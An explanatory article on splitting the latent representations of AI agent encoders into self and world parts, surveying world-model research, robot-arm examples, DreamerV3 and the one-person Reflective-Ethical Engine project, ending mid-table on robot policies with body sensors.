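# Separate self and world representations in the encoders of AI agents

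## What self and world mean inside an agent's encoder

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to accomplish a task. A robot that learns from a camera and joint sensors takes in far more numbers at each moment than it can plan with, so its designers train a neural network, the encoder, to compress them into a short vector, the latent. The agent bases its predictions and decisions on this vector. In most agents, the latent is a single block with no labels showing which entries describe the agent and which describe its surroundings. In a smaller line of research, designers divide the latent into a part for the agent, z_self, and a part for everything else, z_world.

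Dividing an encoder's representations into self and world requires a rule for where the self ends. Researchers have used several rules, which give different answers even in ordinary cases, such as whether a hammer in a robot's grip is part of the self.

### A robot arm at a table

One example is a robot arm bolted to a table, with a fixed camera facing it. The table has a cup that the arm can push and a hammer that it can pick up and hold. A curtain behind the table moves in the wind.

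The state of this scene is its full physical configuration, including the angles and speeds of the joints, the position of the cup, and the force of the wind. The agent cannot access the state directly. Instead, it receives an observation, here a camera image and the joint readings, which omits some of the state. The cup may be hidden behind the arm, for example, and a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. An action is a command, such as one to turn the elbow motor. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), a paper on visual world models, distinguishes the command from the resulting motion because the two can differ; a motor under load may turn less than the command specified. A reward is a number that measures progress on the task, such as 1 when the cup reaches a mark on the table and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action from what it has observed so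 far. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

### Encoders and world models

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines the encoder as a function from the agent's history of observations and actions to a latent z. Many encoders are recurrent and compute the new latent from the previous latent, the last action and the newest image, so the latent can still represent a cup that has disappeared behind the arm. Zhu also warns against confusing the latent with the state. The state belongs to the environment, whereas the network constructs the latent, and the latent's entries need not match physical quantities one to one. This means we can't find the self in a latent simply by looking up the entry for, say, the elbow angle.

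Two kinds of learned model connect latents with actions. A forward model predicts the result of an action, and an inverse model infers the action from the situation before and after it. If z is the present latent, a is the action and z' is the next latent, the forward model is the probability distribution p(z' | z, a), where the bar means "given", and the inverse model is p(a | z, z'). Suppose the arm swings to the right. A forward model predicts where the arm will end up from its starting position and the command. An inverse model infers the command from the two positions, or at least narrows it down, since different commands can have much the same outcome. The curtain's flutter doesn't help the inverse model, because no command causes it.

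People use the term "world model" for many things, and Zhu includes video generators and learned simulators. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) uses it only for models that infer a latent from observations and predict how actions change that latent. The division between self and world concerns models in this narrower sense.

A common design is the recurrent state-space model, which keeps a running memory h beside the latent z. Its equations, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, fit into a cycle of four steps:

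1. The encoder turns the current image, together with the memory, into the latent z.
2. The model predicts. It updates the memory from the old memory, the latent and the action, h' = f(h, z, a), and the new memory gives a distribution over the next latent, p(z' | h').
3. A further network, the decoder, turns h' and z' into an expected image and an expected reward.
4. The next real image and reward arrive, and training compares them with the expected ones. It adjusts the networks to shrink the gap, and likewise the gap between the predicted latent and the latent that the encoder computes from the real image.

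After enough training, the model can predict many steps ahead without new camera images. The agent tries out sequences of commands in latent space, carries out the first command of the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again.

Some world models omit the decoder and compare only latents. Zhu warns that an encoder can then make the next latent perfectly predictable by outputting the same vector for every image, which makes the encoder useless. A decoder prevents this because it cannot reproduce both a cup on the left and a cup on the right from the same vector. However, the latent must then also encode details such as the folds of the curtain, whether or not they matter to the task.

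*Understanding the limits of latent world models* sets two conditions for a good world model. The model must recover all the information about the state from the observations, and predicting the next step from an encoded state must give the same result as encoding the real next state. Neither condition requires the model to separate self from world. A latent that spreads information about the agent's arm, the cup and the curtain across all its entries can satisfy both, so accurate prediction is no evidence that the encoder separates self from world.

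### From one latent to two parts

With a single latent, the forward model is

p(z' | z, a).

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *BRICKS-WM*, call such models monolithic and count most latent world models among them. Cutting the vector in two gives z = (z_self, z_world), and the forward model becomes

p(z_self', z_world' | z_self, z_world, a).

So far this is bookkeeping. The rules of probability allow anyone to rewrite the expression as a product,

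p(z_self' | z_self, z_world, a) × p(z_world' | z_self', z_self, z_world, a),

and the product is correct wherever the cut falls, even if z_self is an arbitrary half of the entries. The division acquires content only when a designer removes some of the inputs. The most drastic version leaves

p(z_self' | z_self, a) × p(z_world' | z_world),

in which the arm follows its commands and the rest of the scene runs on by itself. That suits the curtain. It fails for the cup, whose next position depends on whether the arm is pushing it. It is also slightly wrong about the arm, because the weight of a hammer changes how the arm swings. Zhang and colleagues settle for something in between, in which a small signal passes from the agent part to the background part and no direct signal passes back. They accept some loss of physical completeness in exchange for parts that they can separate.

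### Where the self ends

One way to define z_self is as a representation of the agent's body. In *Efficient RL via Disentangled Environment and Agent Representations*, Gmelin, Bahl and colleagues (2023) train their encoder with a mask of the robot, an image whose pixels are 1 where the robot appears and 0 everywhere else. Under this definition, the self is only the robot arm and excludes a hammer even while the arm is swinging it, because the mask marks only the robot's own parts.

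Nunes, Dehban and colleagues (2024), in *Ego-Foresight*, treat whatever the agent can predict from its own actions as part of the self. They trained a simulated robot on tasks that included hammering and opening a door. Once the robot had picked up the hammer, the model predicted the hammer's motion along with the arm's, because the hammer's motion now followed from the arm's. In the predicted images for the door task, the door stayed mostly still while the arm moved. Nunes and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a consistent relation between the door's movement and the robot's across episodes. The cup on the table resembles the door, because the same sweep of the arm may knock it over or miss it, depending on where it stands.

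A wider definition of the self includes everything the agent can control. Researchers distinguish the endogenous state, which the agent's actions can affect, from the exogenous state, which evolves regardless of them. By this definition, the cup is part of the self because the arm can push it. The hammer is too, even while it lies on the table, as long as the arm can reach it.

| Object | "Self" means the body | "Self" means what the actions predict | "Self" means what the agent can control |
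|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | self | self | self |
| Held hammer | world | self | self |
| Cup | world | world | self |
| Curtain | world | world | world |

The cup's entry in the prediction column is the least secure, because what counts as predictable always depends on what the predictor receives. A forward model given the cup's position can predict the result of a push quite well. The cup counts as world only if the prediction starts from the arm's own configuration and the commands. Nunes and colleagues impose roughly this restriction by giving their predictor the agent features and the actions, and by keeping the agent features few.

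The camera's position also matters. If the camera is on the arm's wrist instead of the wall, every command shifts the entire image in a predictable way, including the table and the curtain. Nunes and colleagues mention self-driving cars as a similar case, since the car's actions control how the scene moves past the camera, not how a body looks. A definition of self by body still excludes the table and the curtain, though a wrist camera may hardly show the body.

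The right division between self and world depends on what the engineer wants to do with the agent. An engineer who wants to give the agent a new arm and keep what it has learned about cups needs the cup in z_world, but one who only wants the agent to ignore the curtain can leave the cup in z_self.

"Self-model" can also mean something quite different, a model that an agent uses to predict its own choices. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish models that predict observations from actions, models that predict actions from observations, and models of the two together. A model may contain complete information about where the arm will go if the command is "right" but none about whether the policy will issue that command.

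The worked example has a hidden bit, a noisy reading of it, and two actions, one that resets the bit at random and one that holds it fixed. Predicting the readings under every possible sequence of actions takes infinitely many states, because longer and longer holds keep producing new degrees of belief about the bit. If a simple controller chooses the actions and never holds more than twice before it resets, a model of the controller and the bit together needs only five states. Work on z_self and z_world mostly concerns the agent's body and its effects, and does not address predicting the agent's choices.

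### Structural split and functional separation

Suppose a designer has settled on a definition and reserves the first 32 entries of the latent for the self and the next 32 for the world. This is a structural split because the architecture has two parts, whatever they end up holding. Functional separation is a stronger property that requires each part to carry its own information and none of the other's, so that nobody could recover the arm's position from z_world or the cup's position from z_self.

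An encoder can have a structural split without functional separation, sometimes by design. Gmelin and colleagues split their encoder's output into two vectors. They train one to reproduce the robot mask and the other to reproduce the entire image, including the robot, so the second vector must also encode information about the robot.

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, studied the gap between structure and function in a network small enough to control completely. The network had two halves of 100 neurons, and each half received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if one was odd and one was even. The halves needed to exchange only one bit to do this, namely whether a digit was odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections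 between the halves from one in each direction to all 10,000.

They scored each half by how much better it served its own digit than the other half's digit:

(own − other) / (own + other).

A score of 1 means complete specialisation and 0 means none. The quantities "own" and "other" were obtained in three ways: by retraining a small readout on each digit, by finding which weights the network needs for each digit, and by measuring how far a half's activity stays the same when only one digit changes. On the readout and activity measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1 per cent of the possible connections remained, which is fewer than a hundred in each direction. On the weight measure, it rose substantially below about 11 per cent. A network could therefore have strongly modular wiring but almost no division of labour.

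These networks had no body and took no actions, so the percentages do not carry over to a robot's encoder. Their task was easier in one respect, though, because each half received only its own digit, while a robot's encoder receives the arm and the cup in the same camera image. In a later study, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that specialisation emerged only when the features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when the network was short of resources.

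### Where the notation comes from

The names z_self and z_world come from the Reflective-Ethical Engine, a one-person project. Its home page, Latent Fields' *Reflective-Ethical Engine (REE)* (2026), presents a design for agents that must act under uncertainty while affecting others. Latent Fields' *SD-004 + SD-005 Encoder Co-Design Specification* (2026) names Daniel Golden as the developer. In *the cognifold*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the engine's developer reports being a psychiatrist, not a machine-learning researcher, and having worked on it alone since about 2021. The specification replaces an earlier single latent, z_gamma, with z_self and z_world. It reports that the split is so far only structural, since z_world responded more strongly to events in the body than z_self did.

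Most research on similar divisions uses other symbols. Zhang and colleagues write s^ag for the agent's part and s^bg for the other part. Nunes and colleagues write h_a and h_s, and Gmelin and colleagues write z_R and z. These pairs are not interchangeable, because h_s and z both cover the look of the whole scene, while s^bg is meant to leave the agent out.

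## Reasons to separate self from world, and reasons not to

Researchers who divide an agent's latent representation into self and world parts hope that the agent will learn faster, distinguish its own effects from other events, and explore better. They also hope to reuse parts of what it has learned. Faster learning and reuse both depend on how much a model has to learn.

### How much there is to learn

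Simplify the robot's table so that the arm and the cup can each be in 10 positions and the arm has 4 actions. A joint model must learn what follows from every combination of arm position, cup position and action, which makes 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 cases. If the arm affects the cup only when both are in the same position, separate models have far fewer:

| What the model predicts | What the prediction depends on | Cases |
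|---|---|---|
| Arm | arm position and action | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| Untouched cup | cup position | 10 |
| Touched cup | shared position and action | 10 × 4 = 40 |

The total is 90 if contact leaves the arm's motion unchanged. If the cup is heavy enough to slow the arm, the model must also learn where the arm ends up in each of the 40 contact cases, and the total rises to 130. The split also helps only if contact is rare. If a string tied the cup to the arm, the cup's next position would always depend on the arm's, so the cup's model alone would have 400 cases and the split would not reduce the total.

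A second cup raises the joint model's count to 4,000. With the arm in one model and both cups in another, there are 900 cases: 40 for the arm, 100 for the cups when the arm touches neither, and 760 for when it touches at least one. Giving each cup its own model reduces the total to 140, as long as the cups don't affect each other. Dividing the world into objects can therefore matter as much as dividing self from world. The self-world division also saves a smaller share of the cases as cups are added, because the arm touches at least one cup in more of the combinations, about 65 per cent with ten cups.

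These counts describe a lookup table, in which learning one case doesn't help with any other. A neural network can generalise, and it may find the separate parts without a designer's help. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences that five hidden processes produced together. At each step the network received one combined symbol, with no indication that five processes had produced it. Tracking all five jointly takes 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes two each, or 10 in all. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activity, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135.

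A single latent can thus achieve the saving without a designed split, at least in a network that takes no actions. But Shai and colleagues had built the processes themselves, so they could locate the directions for each process by varying it while holding the others fixed. An engineer with a trained robot has no labels for the separate processes.

The count also assumes that the model must be right about all 400 combinations, but an agent that follows one policy may encounter only a few dozen of them. Baltieri and colleagues point out that a compact representation learned from an agent's experience may describe the environment only as the agent encounters it under that policy. A single latent can look compact for this reason and then fail when the policy changes. Separate models are more likely to keep working, because they can combine a familiar arm position with a familiar cup position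 even if the two have never occurred together.

### Learning to control the body first

A value function assigns to each situation the total reward that the agent can expect from there on. Gmelin and colleagues write it as

V(z) = V_R(z_R) + V_C(z),

where z_R is their z_self and z describes the whole scene, robot included. V_R depends on the robot alone, and V_C is a coupling term for its interaction with the surroundings. They introduce this form as one that loses no generality, which is correct but for an uninteresting reason. Take any V_R and define

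V_C(z) = V(z) − V_R(z_R).

The two terms now add up to V. V_C depends on z, which contains the information in z_R, so V_C can compensate for any choice of V_R, including V_R = 0. Every value function can therefore be written as this sum, so the sum doesn't show that a divided latent can represent something a single latent can't.

In many manipulation tasks the robot must move to some location before it can touch anything, so Gmelin and colleagues expect V_R to dominate for much of each attempt. Their main claim is that an encoder that represents the robot explicitly should make it easier for the agent to learn this movement first and then go on to handling objects.

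This is plausible if the cup always starts in the same place, because the arm's position alone determines its distance from the cup. If the cup starts somewhere new each time, the distance depends on both positions and belongs in V_C, even though the arm hasn't touched anything yet. The argument fits walking, where most of the reward comes from the body's own motion, better than reaching for things that move around.

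Gmelin and colleagues also ran a toy test of the idea. The agent was a point on a plane that had to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle, and it received a noisy, scrambled version of all the positions. One encoder learned only from this input, while the other also received a view of the point alone, the equivalent of a robot mask. When the surroundings were noisier than the agent's own position, the extra view reduced the final distance to the goal from 1.35 to 1.09. The distances without and with the extra view were 1.09 and 1.08 when the noise was equal, and 1.40 and 1.36 when the agent's position was noisier.

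The reward in this test depended on the point's distance from the goal and from the obstacle, so neither part belongs in V_R, and the gain must have another source. Their appendix suggests that it comes from how an encoder learns to reproduce its input. Such an encoder uses its capacity for whatever varies most, so if the surroundings vary more than the agent, it loses details about the agent. A separate training target for the agent preserves them. That is a good reason to train on the agent separately, but not yet a reason to divide the latent, and the second encoder also had more information to work with. Their robot experiments test the division more directly, since performance fell when they kept the mask as a training target but didn't divide the latent.

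### Replacing the body or the scene

If an engineer replaces the arm, the joint model has to relearn all 400 cases. Separate models have to relearn only the arm's 40 and can keep the cup's 50, as long as the new arm's four actions push the cup the same way the old arm's did. Separate models also reduce relearning when the task changes but the arm stays the same. Gmelin and colleagues give the example of a robot that has learned to open a door and doesn't need to relearn what its own arm looks like to open a drawer.

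Reuse requires dividing the forward model as well as the latent, with a limited signal between the parts. BRICKS-WM (Zhang et al.) notes that many models already divide a scene into objects but train one joint predictor for how all of them change. An engineer can't freeze the cup's part of such a predictor, because its weights also depend on the arm.

The new arm's signals must also follow the distribution that the old cup model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues make this a condition of reusing a background model with a new agent. A much stronger arm would break the condition by pushing the cup harder than in any of the training data. In their experiments, a frozen background model did best with new agents in settings related to the old one.

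The clearest advantage of a designed split over one that a network finds by itself is that its parts can be reused. A single latent may represent the arm and the cup in separate directions, as the transformers did with their five processes, but an engineer who doesn't know which directions represent which object can't extract either one for reuse.

### Telling one's own effects from other events

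If the cup slides while the arm is pushing it, the cause may be the push or a tilted table. *DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind BRICKS-WM) defines the "world effect" as the change that would have occurred if the agent had done nothing at that step, and the "action effect" as the rest of the total change.

An agent using LeWM, an existing world model, pushed a block to a target in 94 per cent of attempts on a flat surface. When gravity also pulled the block across the surface, success fell to 32 per cent. The drop might have come from a lack of examples of gravity acting alone. To test this, the model was retrained with 30 per cent of the data showing no action, but the success rate was still only 30 per cent.

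Part of the fall is probably because a sliding block is harder to place, even with a perfect model. Zhang, Du and colleagues got better evidence by giving the model a second output, which they trained to stay the same whatever the action. This raised success by an average of 13.1 percentage points for LeWM and 10.2 for another model, DINO-WM, across three tasks with gravity or drift.

But Zhang, Du and colleagues did not divide the latent. The second output shaped the encoder during training, and they removed it before the agent used the model. Their result supports separating causes in the training signal, which doesn't require separate parts in the latent. Separating by cause also differs from using a body mask, because it treats an arm sagging under its own weight as a world effect and a cup's movement when the arm pushes it as an action effect.

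A network may partly make this distinction without a special training signal. In *From Prediction to Self* (2026), a very small network predicted four streams of numbers while its own output altered one of them. When the experiment cut off the output's influence, the network recovered to 74.8 per cent of its earlier accuracy. A control network, whose "action" came from an unrelated random process, recovered to 57.2 per cent. The paper interprets this as an implicit division between self and world, but the evidence is indirect because recovery measures how well a network adapts to losing its action, not how it stored the action's effects.

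### Exploring by predicting one's own errors

The argument from exploration uses "self-model" in a different sense, to mean a model of the agent's own errors. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) placed a simulated agent in a room ten metres square with one or two objects. The agent could move, turn, and push or twist any object in view and within two metres. It received no external reward.

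The agent's world model was an inverse model that worked from camera images. Its self-model took the two latest images and a proposed action, and predicted the size of the world model's error over the next several steps. At each step the agent rated 1,000 random actions and favoured those with the highest predicted error. It therefore sought out what it could not yet predict, and did so less as the world model improved.

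The world model's error fell at first, as it learned the effects of the agent's own movement. The error then rose again because the agent had turned to the objects, which were harder to predict. When there were two objects, the agent went on to gather both and play with them together if its self-model predicted 40 steps ahead, but not if it predicted only five.

Haber and colleagues compared the full agent with one that acted at random and with one whose world-model encoder kept its random initial weights:

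| Measure, with one object in the room | Random actions | Self-model chooses | Self-model chooses, encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with an object in reach | 0.40% | 61.1% | 47.9% |
| Accuracy on forward motion, no object in reach | 96.0% | 95.3% | 56.0% |
| Accuracy on forces applied to objects | 42.1% | 51.1% | 33.1% |
| Recognition among 16 shapes | 12.3% | 28.5% | 22.0% |
| Error in locating the object, in pixels | 5.94 | 4.36 | 10.14 |

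The self-model greatly changed the agent's behaviour and improved what its encoder learned about objects. But these comparisons concern how the agent chooses its actions and whether its encoder learns, and none of them tests whether the latent should have two parts. A companion paper, *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018), describes the error predictor as a separate network with its own image encoder. Neither paper reports a version in which both predictors share one latent. The companion paper also describes the agent as an invisible sphere, so the images contained no body for a z_self to represent.

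The experiment does bear on the argument about learning order, because its agent had an undivided encoder and still mastered its own movement first and objects later, as Gmelin and colleagues expect of a divided one. Random actions produced the same early success at predicting movement because movement was common in the data.

An agent that looks for errors can also get stuck on things it will never predict. Haber and colleagues give the example of pressing an object into the floor. The object stays still whatever the force, so no inverse model can infer the force from the images. For a model that predicts future images, the curtain behind the table would cause a similar problem. An agent that knew it couldn't control the curtain could ignore it. A self-world division would therefore be useful in exploration, though Haber and colleagues didn't test this.

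### The case for a single latent

Most useful robot tasks involve contact, which makes the arm and the objects depend on each other. A cup resists the hand that pushes it, and the floor pushes back on a walking robot's foot. In BRICKS-WM, the agent model receives nothing directly from the background model. Zhang and colleagues reply that each new image brings the effects of contact into the agent's latent anyway. That helps while the robot is moving, but when it plans many steps ahead, it has no new images. If a plan takes the arm towards a wall, the model will predict that the arm passes straight through unless the arm's latent contains the wall's position, and storing it there means that information about the world has leaked into z_self.

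Separate parts can also lose information about how the arm and the cup are related. Suppose the camera loses sight of the gripper while it is holding the cup, and the two are equally likely to be on the left or the right. A joint model can record that they are together. If z_self records only "left or right, 50 per cent each" for the arm and z_world records the same for the cup, combining them gives a 25 per cent chance that the arm is on the left and the cup on the right, even though the gripper is holding the cup. Shai and colleagues prove that tracking parts separately loses nothing when the parts are independent given the observations, but otherwise loses some accuracy. When they added noise that broke this independence, their transformers first settled on about 10 dimensions and later, with enough noise, used more to capture the missing relations. A rigid split rules out that expansion,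 which a single latent allows.

Tools make any fixed boundary between self and world awkward. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) counts a robot's end-effector, the device at the tip of its arm, as part of the agent, because the agent can choose or design it for a task. It counts the objects the robot manipulates as part of the environment. By this definition, a hammer is part of the self when it is bolted to the wrist and part of the world when it is held in a gripper, although it swings in much the same way. A single latent can represent the swing without assigning the hammer to either.

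The most useful division may be something other than self and world. *PrismWAM* (2026) separates a scene's appearance from its physical layout. Its model predicts an image of the goal, then predicts depth images showing how the scene will move towards that goal, and derives the robot's actions from those depth predictions. The positions of the arm and the cup are on the same side of this division, which makes sense for grasping, where the gap between them matters most. The method outperformed many models that had far more pretraining on robot actions, without needing to identify the self.

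A badly placed boundary can do more harm than good. If a designer reserves 32 entries for an arm that needs only 12, the other 20 are wasted while z_world has too few. If the designer discards the curtain as irrelevant, the agent loses its only sign of a wind that may also tip over a paper cup. An encoder with one latent can instead learn from the task how to use its capacity.

The best practical argument for not splitting the latent into self and world is the performance of DreamerV3, a learning algorithm with an undivided latent. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested it on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, using the same settings for all of them. The tasks included Atari games, three-dimensional mazes and simulated robots, which it controlled from body sensors in one set of tests and from camera images in another. It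 matched or beat algorithms that specialists had tuned for particular domains. In every training run on the video game *Minecraft*, it learned to collect diamonds without human examples.

DreamerV3's policy and value function use one model state, which consists of the running memory h and the latent z. Hafner and colleagues divided the memory into eight blocks to save computation, but no block is reserved for information about the agent, and the network mixes information between them. Performance depended mostly on training the latent to reproduce the input, which doesn't separate information about the agent from information about the world. A mask marking the agent's body would have been hard to define for many of the tasks, since a first-person maze shows no body and an Atari player may control a paddle or a spaceship. An engineer who wants one method for all of these tasks therefore has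 good reason not to divide the latent.

DreamerV3 performs well across many tasks without separating self from world, so a split isn't necessary for strong performance. Hafner and colleagues didn't compare versions with and without a split, so their results don't show whether one would have made a difference. In Scientific American (2025), the computer scientist Keyon Vafa described the paper as an effort to train one algorithm to do well across diverse tasks, which is a different question from how to organise the latent. BRICKS-WM, which has a split, offers a closer comparison. It performed about as well as DreamerV3 when both learned from scratch, so the split neither clearly improved nor clearly harmed control in those tasks. DreamerV3 wasn't tested on replacing the body, where a split should help most.

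*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), which introduced Dreamer 4, states that earlier world models could not accurately predict object interactions in complex environments. Contact is therefore also hard to predict for models that use a single latent.

### Keeping a connection between the parts

Several of these objections apply only to a split that cuts the parts off from each other. A divided model can keep a coupling term. BRICKS-WM does this with an interface latent, a small vector i that is the only route from the body model to the scene model. In the notation used here, its forward model is

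p(z_self' | z_self, a) × p(i | z_self', a) × p(z_world' | z_world, i).

The arm moves first. The interface then turns the action and the arm's new position into a signal, such as a force, which the scene model uses to move the cup. Because the signal depends on where the arm actually went, it can differ from a signal based on the command alone.

The interface receives no information about the cup, so it cannot determine whether the arm is touching the cup. Its signal has to give the hand's rough position, and the scene model must compute the rest. If the scene model were a lookup table, this would bring back most of the 400 cases, because the table would need an entry for every combination of cup position and signal. A network can avoid this by learning once that a distant hand has no effect on the cup, so the reduction in cases comes from the network's generalisation as well as from the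 split.

To handle a heavy cup or a wall, a designer could add a second signal, j, from the scene to the body:

p(z_self' | z_self, a, j).

The arm model could then predict a collision without storing the whole scene in z_self. Zhang and colleagues decided against such a channel because it makes the parts depend on each other and so harder to reuse. A body model that relies on j works only with scenes that produce j in the form the model was trained on.

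Letting the signals i and j carry more information helps the model predict contact, but it weakens the reason for having two parts. If i and j carried everything, the two parts would amount to a single latent with sections labeled "self" and "world". How much the signals need to carry depends on the object. The curtain requires nothing, the cup requires a brief force, and a hammer in the robot's grip requires a continuous exchange in both directions.

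## Separate encoders for body sensors and outside sensors

Many robots have two kinds of sensors. Some, called proprioceptive sensors, measure the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, gripper position or battery charge. Others, such as cameras, measure the surroundings. The simplest way to divide a latent is to give each kind of sensor its own encoder, so that one turns the body readings into z_self and the other turns the camera image into z_world. The designer needs no mask of the robot and no extra training objective.

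For the arm at the table, this keeps the cup and the curtain out of z_self fairly well, because the joint angles carry no information about either until the arm touches something. But the arm still gets into z_world, because it is in the camera's view. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026), for example, tested DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, on simulated tasks with cubes. A linear readout from its features tracked the state of the gripper with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect.

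### Two encoders can feed one latent

Having two encoders doesn't guarantee a latent with two parts. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) describes a world model in which DINOv2 turns the image into features u, and a small trainable layer turns the body readings into features v. A linear projection then converts both into one compact latent, in outline

z = W_u u + W_v v,

where W_u and W_v are tables of learned weights. Every entry of z can draw on both sensors. One entry might hold the cup's position minus the gripper's, which is useful for grasping and belongs to neither self nor world. To get a division, the designer would have to fix many of the weights at zero, so that some entries of z received only u and the rest only v. World models in the style of DreamerV3 can also take images and joint readings through separate encoders, and they too end up with one undivided model state.

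Other models do keep the two apart in the latent. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) examines two of them, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, and writes their latent as z = (z^v, z^p), with v for vision (here z_world) and p for proprioception (here z_self). The planner compares the predicted end of each plan, marked with a hat, with a goal g:

cost = (1/d_v) ‖ẑ^v − z_g^v‖² + 0.1 × (1/d_p) ‖ẑ^p − z_g^p‖².

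Here d_v and d_p are the numbers of entries in the two parts. The division lets the designer choose how much weight to give to the robot's body ending up in the right place, in this case a tenth of the weight given to the image.

But a single predictor predicts the next state of both parts, so after one step either part may contain information from the other. One example is the model in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), which steers a ball through simple mazes. It divides the image into 256 patches and combines the ball's measured position, a separate input, with the features of every patch. A transformer then predicts the next image features and the next position as separate outputs.

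### The Reflective-Ethical Engine's two encoders

The Reflective-Ethical Engine, the one-person project that uses the names z_self and z_world, divides its latent by sensor more strictly. Its agent lives in a grid world with hazards, and it can contaminate cells by its own actions. Latent Fields specifies two encoders:

- Ten body inputs, covering position, health, energy and the agent's "footprint", go to a z_self of 32 numbers.
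- Fifty-four outside inputs, covering the cells around the agent and the contamination in them, go to a z_world of 32 numbers.

The reason for the split is moral attribution. Developer Daniel Golden wants the agent to keep a record of the harm it causes, and a change in its own position or energy shouldn't count towards that record. The design therefore also restricts which modules may use each part:

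| Module | Job | z_self | z_world |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | long-range prediction | reads | reads |
| E2 | fast forward model | reads and writes | reads |
| E3 | judges harm and progress towards goals | no access | reads and writes |
| Hippocampal module | proposes sequences of actions | no access | reads, through summaries of what each action would do |
| Residue field | records the agent's effects on the world | no access | reads |

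Each of the first three modules also trains on its own kind of error. According to Latent Fields' *Efficiency and Dimensionality Hypothesis* (2026), this should stop the errors from pulling shared weights in different directions, so the system can work with fewer dimensions.

In March 2026 the project tested whether the two parts had specialised by comparing how strongly each responded to events in the body. A positive "selectivity margin" would have meant that z_self responded more, but the margin was −0.137, so z_world was more sensitive. The project's records conflict on the result of an earlier test of the same split. The specification lists it as a pass, with the caveat that it relied on aggregate correlations, while the *Efficiency and Dimensionality Hypothesis*, dated a day later, lists it as a failure with a world-selectivity margin of −0.1252.

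A second measure, the calibration gap, measures whether the agent's predictions distinguish harm it causes from harm that would happen anyway. The gap was 0.0007 against a target of 0.05, no better than chance. The forward model predicted almost the same next z_world for the action the agent took as for an alternative. Its prediction error was still only about 0.0003 to 0.0005, because it had learned to output roughly the z_world it was given.

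Latent Fields traces the failure to the agent's point of view. The outside inputs describe the cells around the agent, so they shift whenever it moves. Suppose the view is five cells by five and the agent steps to the right. Twenty of the 25 cells are still in view, but each now appears one place to the left, and five new cells have appeared. A hazard that hasn't moved now occupies a different entry in the input. The body inputs, however, may change by only one in a single coordinate. An encoder that receives this view will respond strongly to the agent's steps even if no body sensor is connected to it.

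This accounts well for the negative margin but less well for the tiny gap. Stepping left and stepping right shift the view in opposite directions, which should make the predictions for the two actions differ more. Another flaw in the design is a better explanation. The encoder smoothed z_world over time, using

z_world = 0.3 × new value + 0.7 × old value,

so an event lasting one step appeared at only 30 per cent of its strength, and copying the old value was a good prediction whatever the agent did. Smoothing can't explain the margin, though, since it would also have muted z_world's response to the body. The project later raised the 0.3 to at least 0.9, and it added a correction that subtracts the shift expected from the agent's own step.

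A negative margin doesn't mean that z_self records the body poorly, or that the view has leaked into it, since the view never reaches the z_self encoder. The agent could also still act sensibly. An agent that planned with summaries drawn from z_world survived for 193.6 steps, compared with 32.7 for one that chose its plans at random. Knowing where a hazard is relative to oneself helps in avoiding it, and a view from the body provides that information. These figures don't show that the split helped, because it wasn't compared with a single latent. Latent Fields planned such a comparison, using one latent of 64 numbers, but made it conditional on a successful rerun of the selectivity test.

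### Later versions of the project

This evidence is small in scale. Latent Fields' *Documentation Refactoring Changelog* (2026) describes a related test on a ten-by-ten grid. Latent Fields' *Roadmap* (2026) counts about 198 experiments by early April 2026, of which 51 passed, 123 failed and 22 ended in errors. The roadmap attributes the many failures to aggressive testing of an unfinished system.

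The two-way division was also too coarse for the project. After tracing a cluster of failures to the mixing of harm signals with other signals in z_world, the project moved the harm signals into a separate latent in March 2026. New versions of three of the failed experiments then passed. Contact with a hazard is hard to classify by sensor because it is an event in the world that the agent registers as damage to itself.

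By June the project had also concluded that 32 numbers were too few for z_world. Latent Fields' *SD-031* (2026) reports that a forward model on the small z_world explained 72 to 94 per cent of the variation in what came next, but that z_world lacked the spatial detail needed to tell the agent's effects from other events. The new module designed to make this distinction requires at least 128 numbers. It is part of a redesign that followed 28 failed tests of the earlier attribution method.

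The self side has changed less. Latent Fields' *SD-030* (2026) describes the z_self encoder as a single layer with no memory, and defers a dedicated forward model for z_self to the project's next version. It also describes E2 as still running on the combined latent. This conflicts with the rules about which components may read and write what, so those rules are better read as a plan than as a description of the running code. Neither *SD-030* nor *SD-031* gives a new selectivity margin.

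### Whether body sensors help a robot's policy

Research on robot arms includes larger tests of separate body encoders. Most of this research uses imitation learning, in which a network, called a policy, learns to reproduce the actions in human or scripted demonstrations. These policies have no forward model, so the tests measure the value of the body input, not of a divided world model.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, gave one policy camera images alone. Another also received the gripper's position, orientation and degree of opening, through an encoder of its own, and the network joined the two sets of features end to end before choosing an action. The objects started in a new place each time, while in all tasks the gripper started in the same place. The policy with body input did worse on all 14 tasks:

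| Policy | Average success, 8 simulated tasks | Successes, 6 real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 72.6% | 76 of 120 |
| Camera and body | 62.8% | 52 of 120 |
| Camera and body, with slower learning from the body | 80.7% | 99 of 120 |

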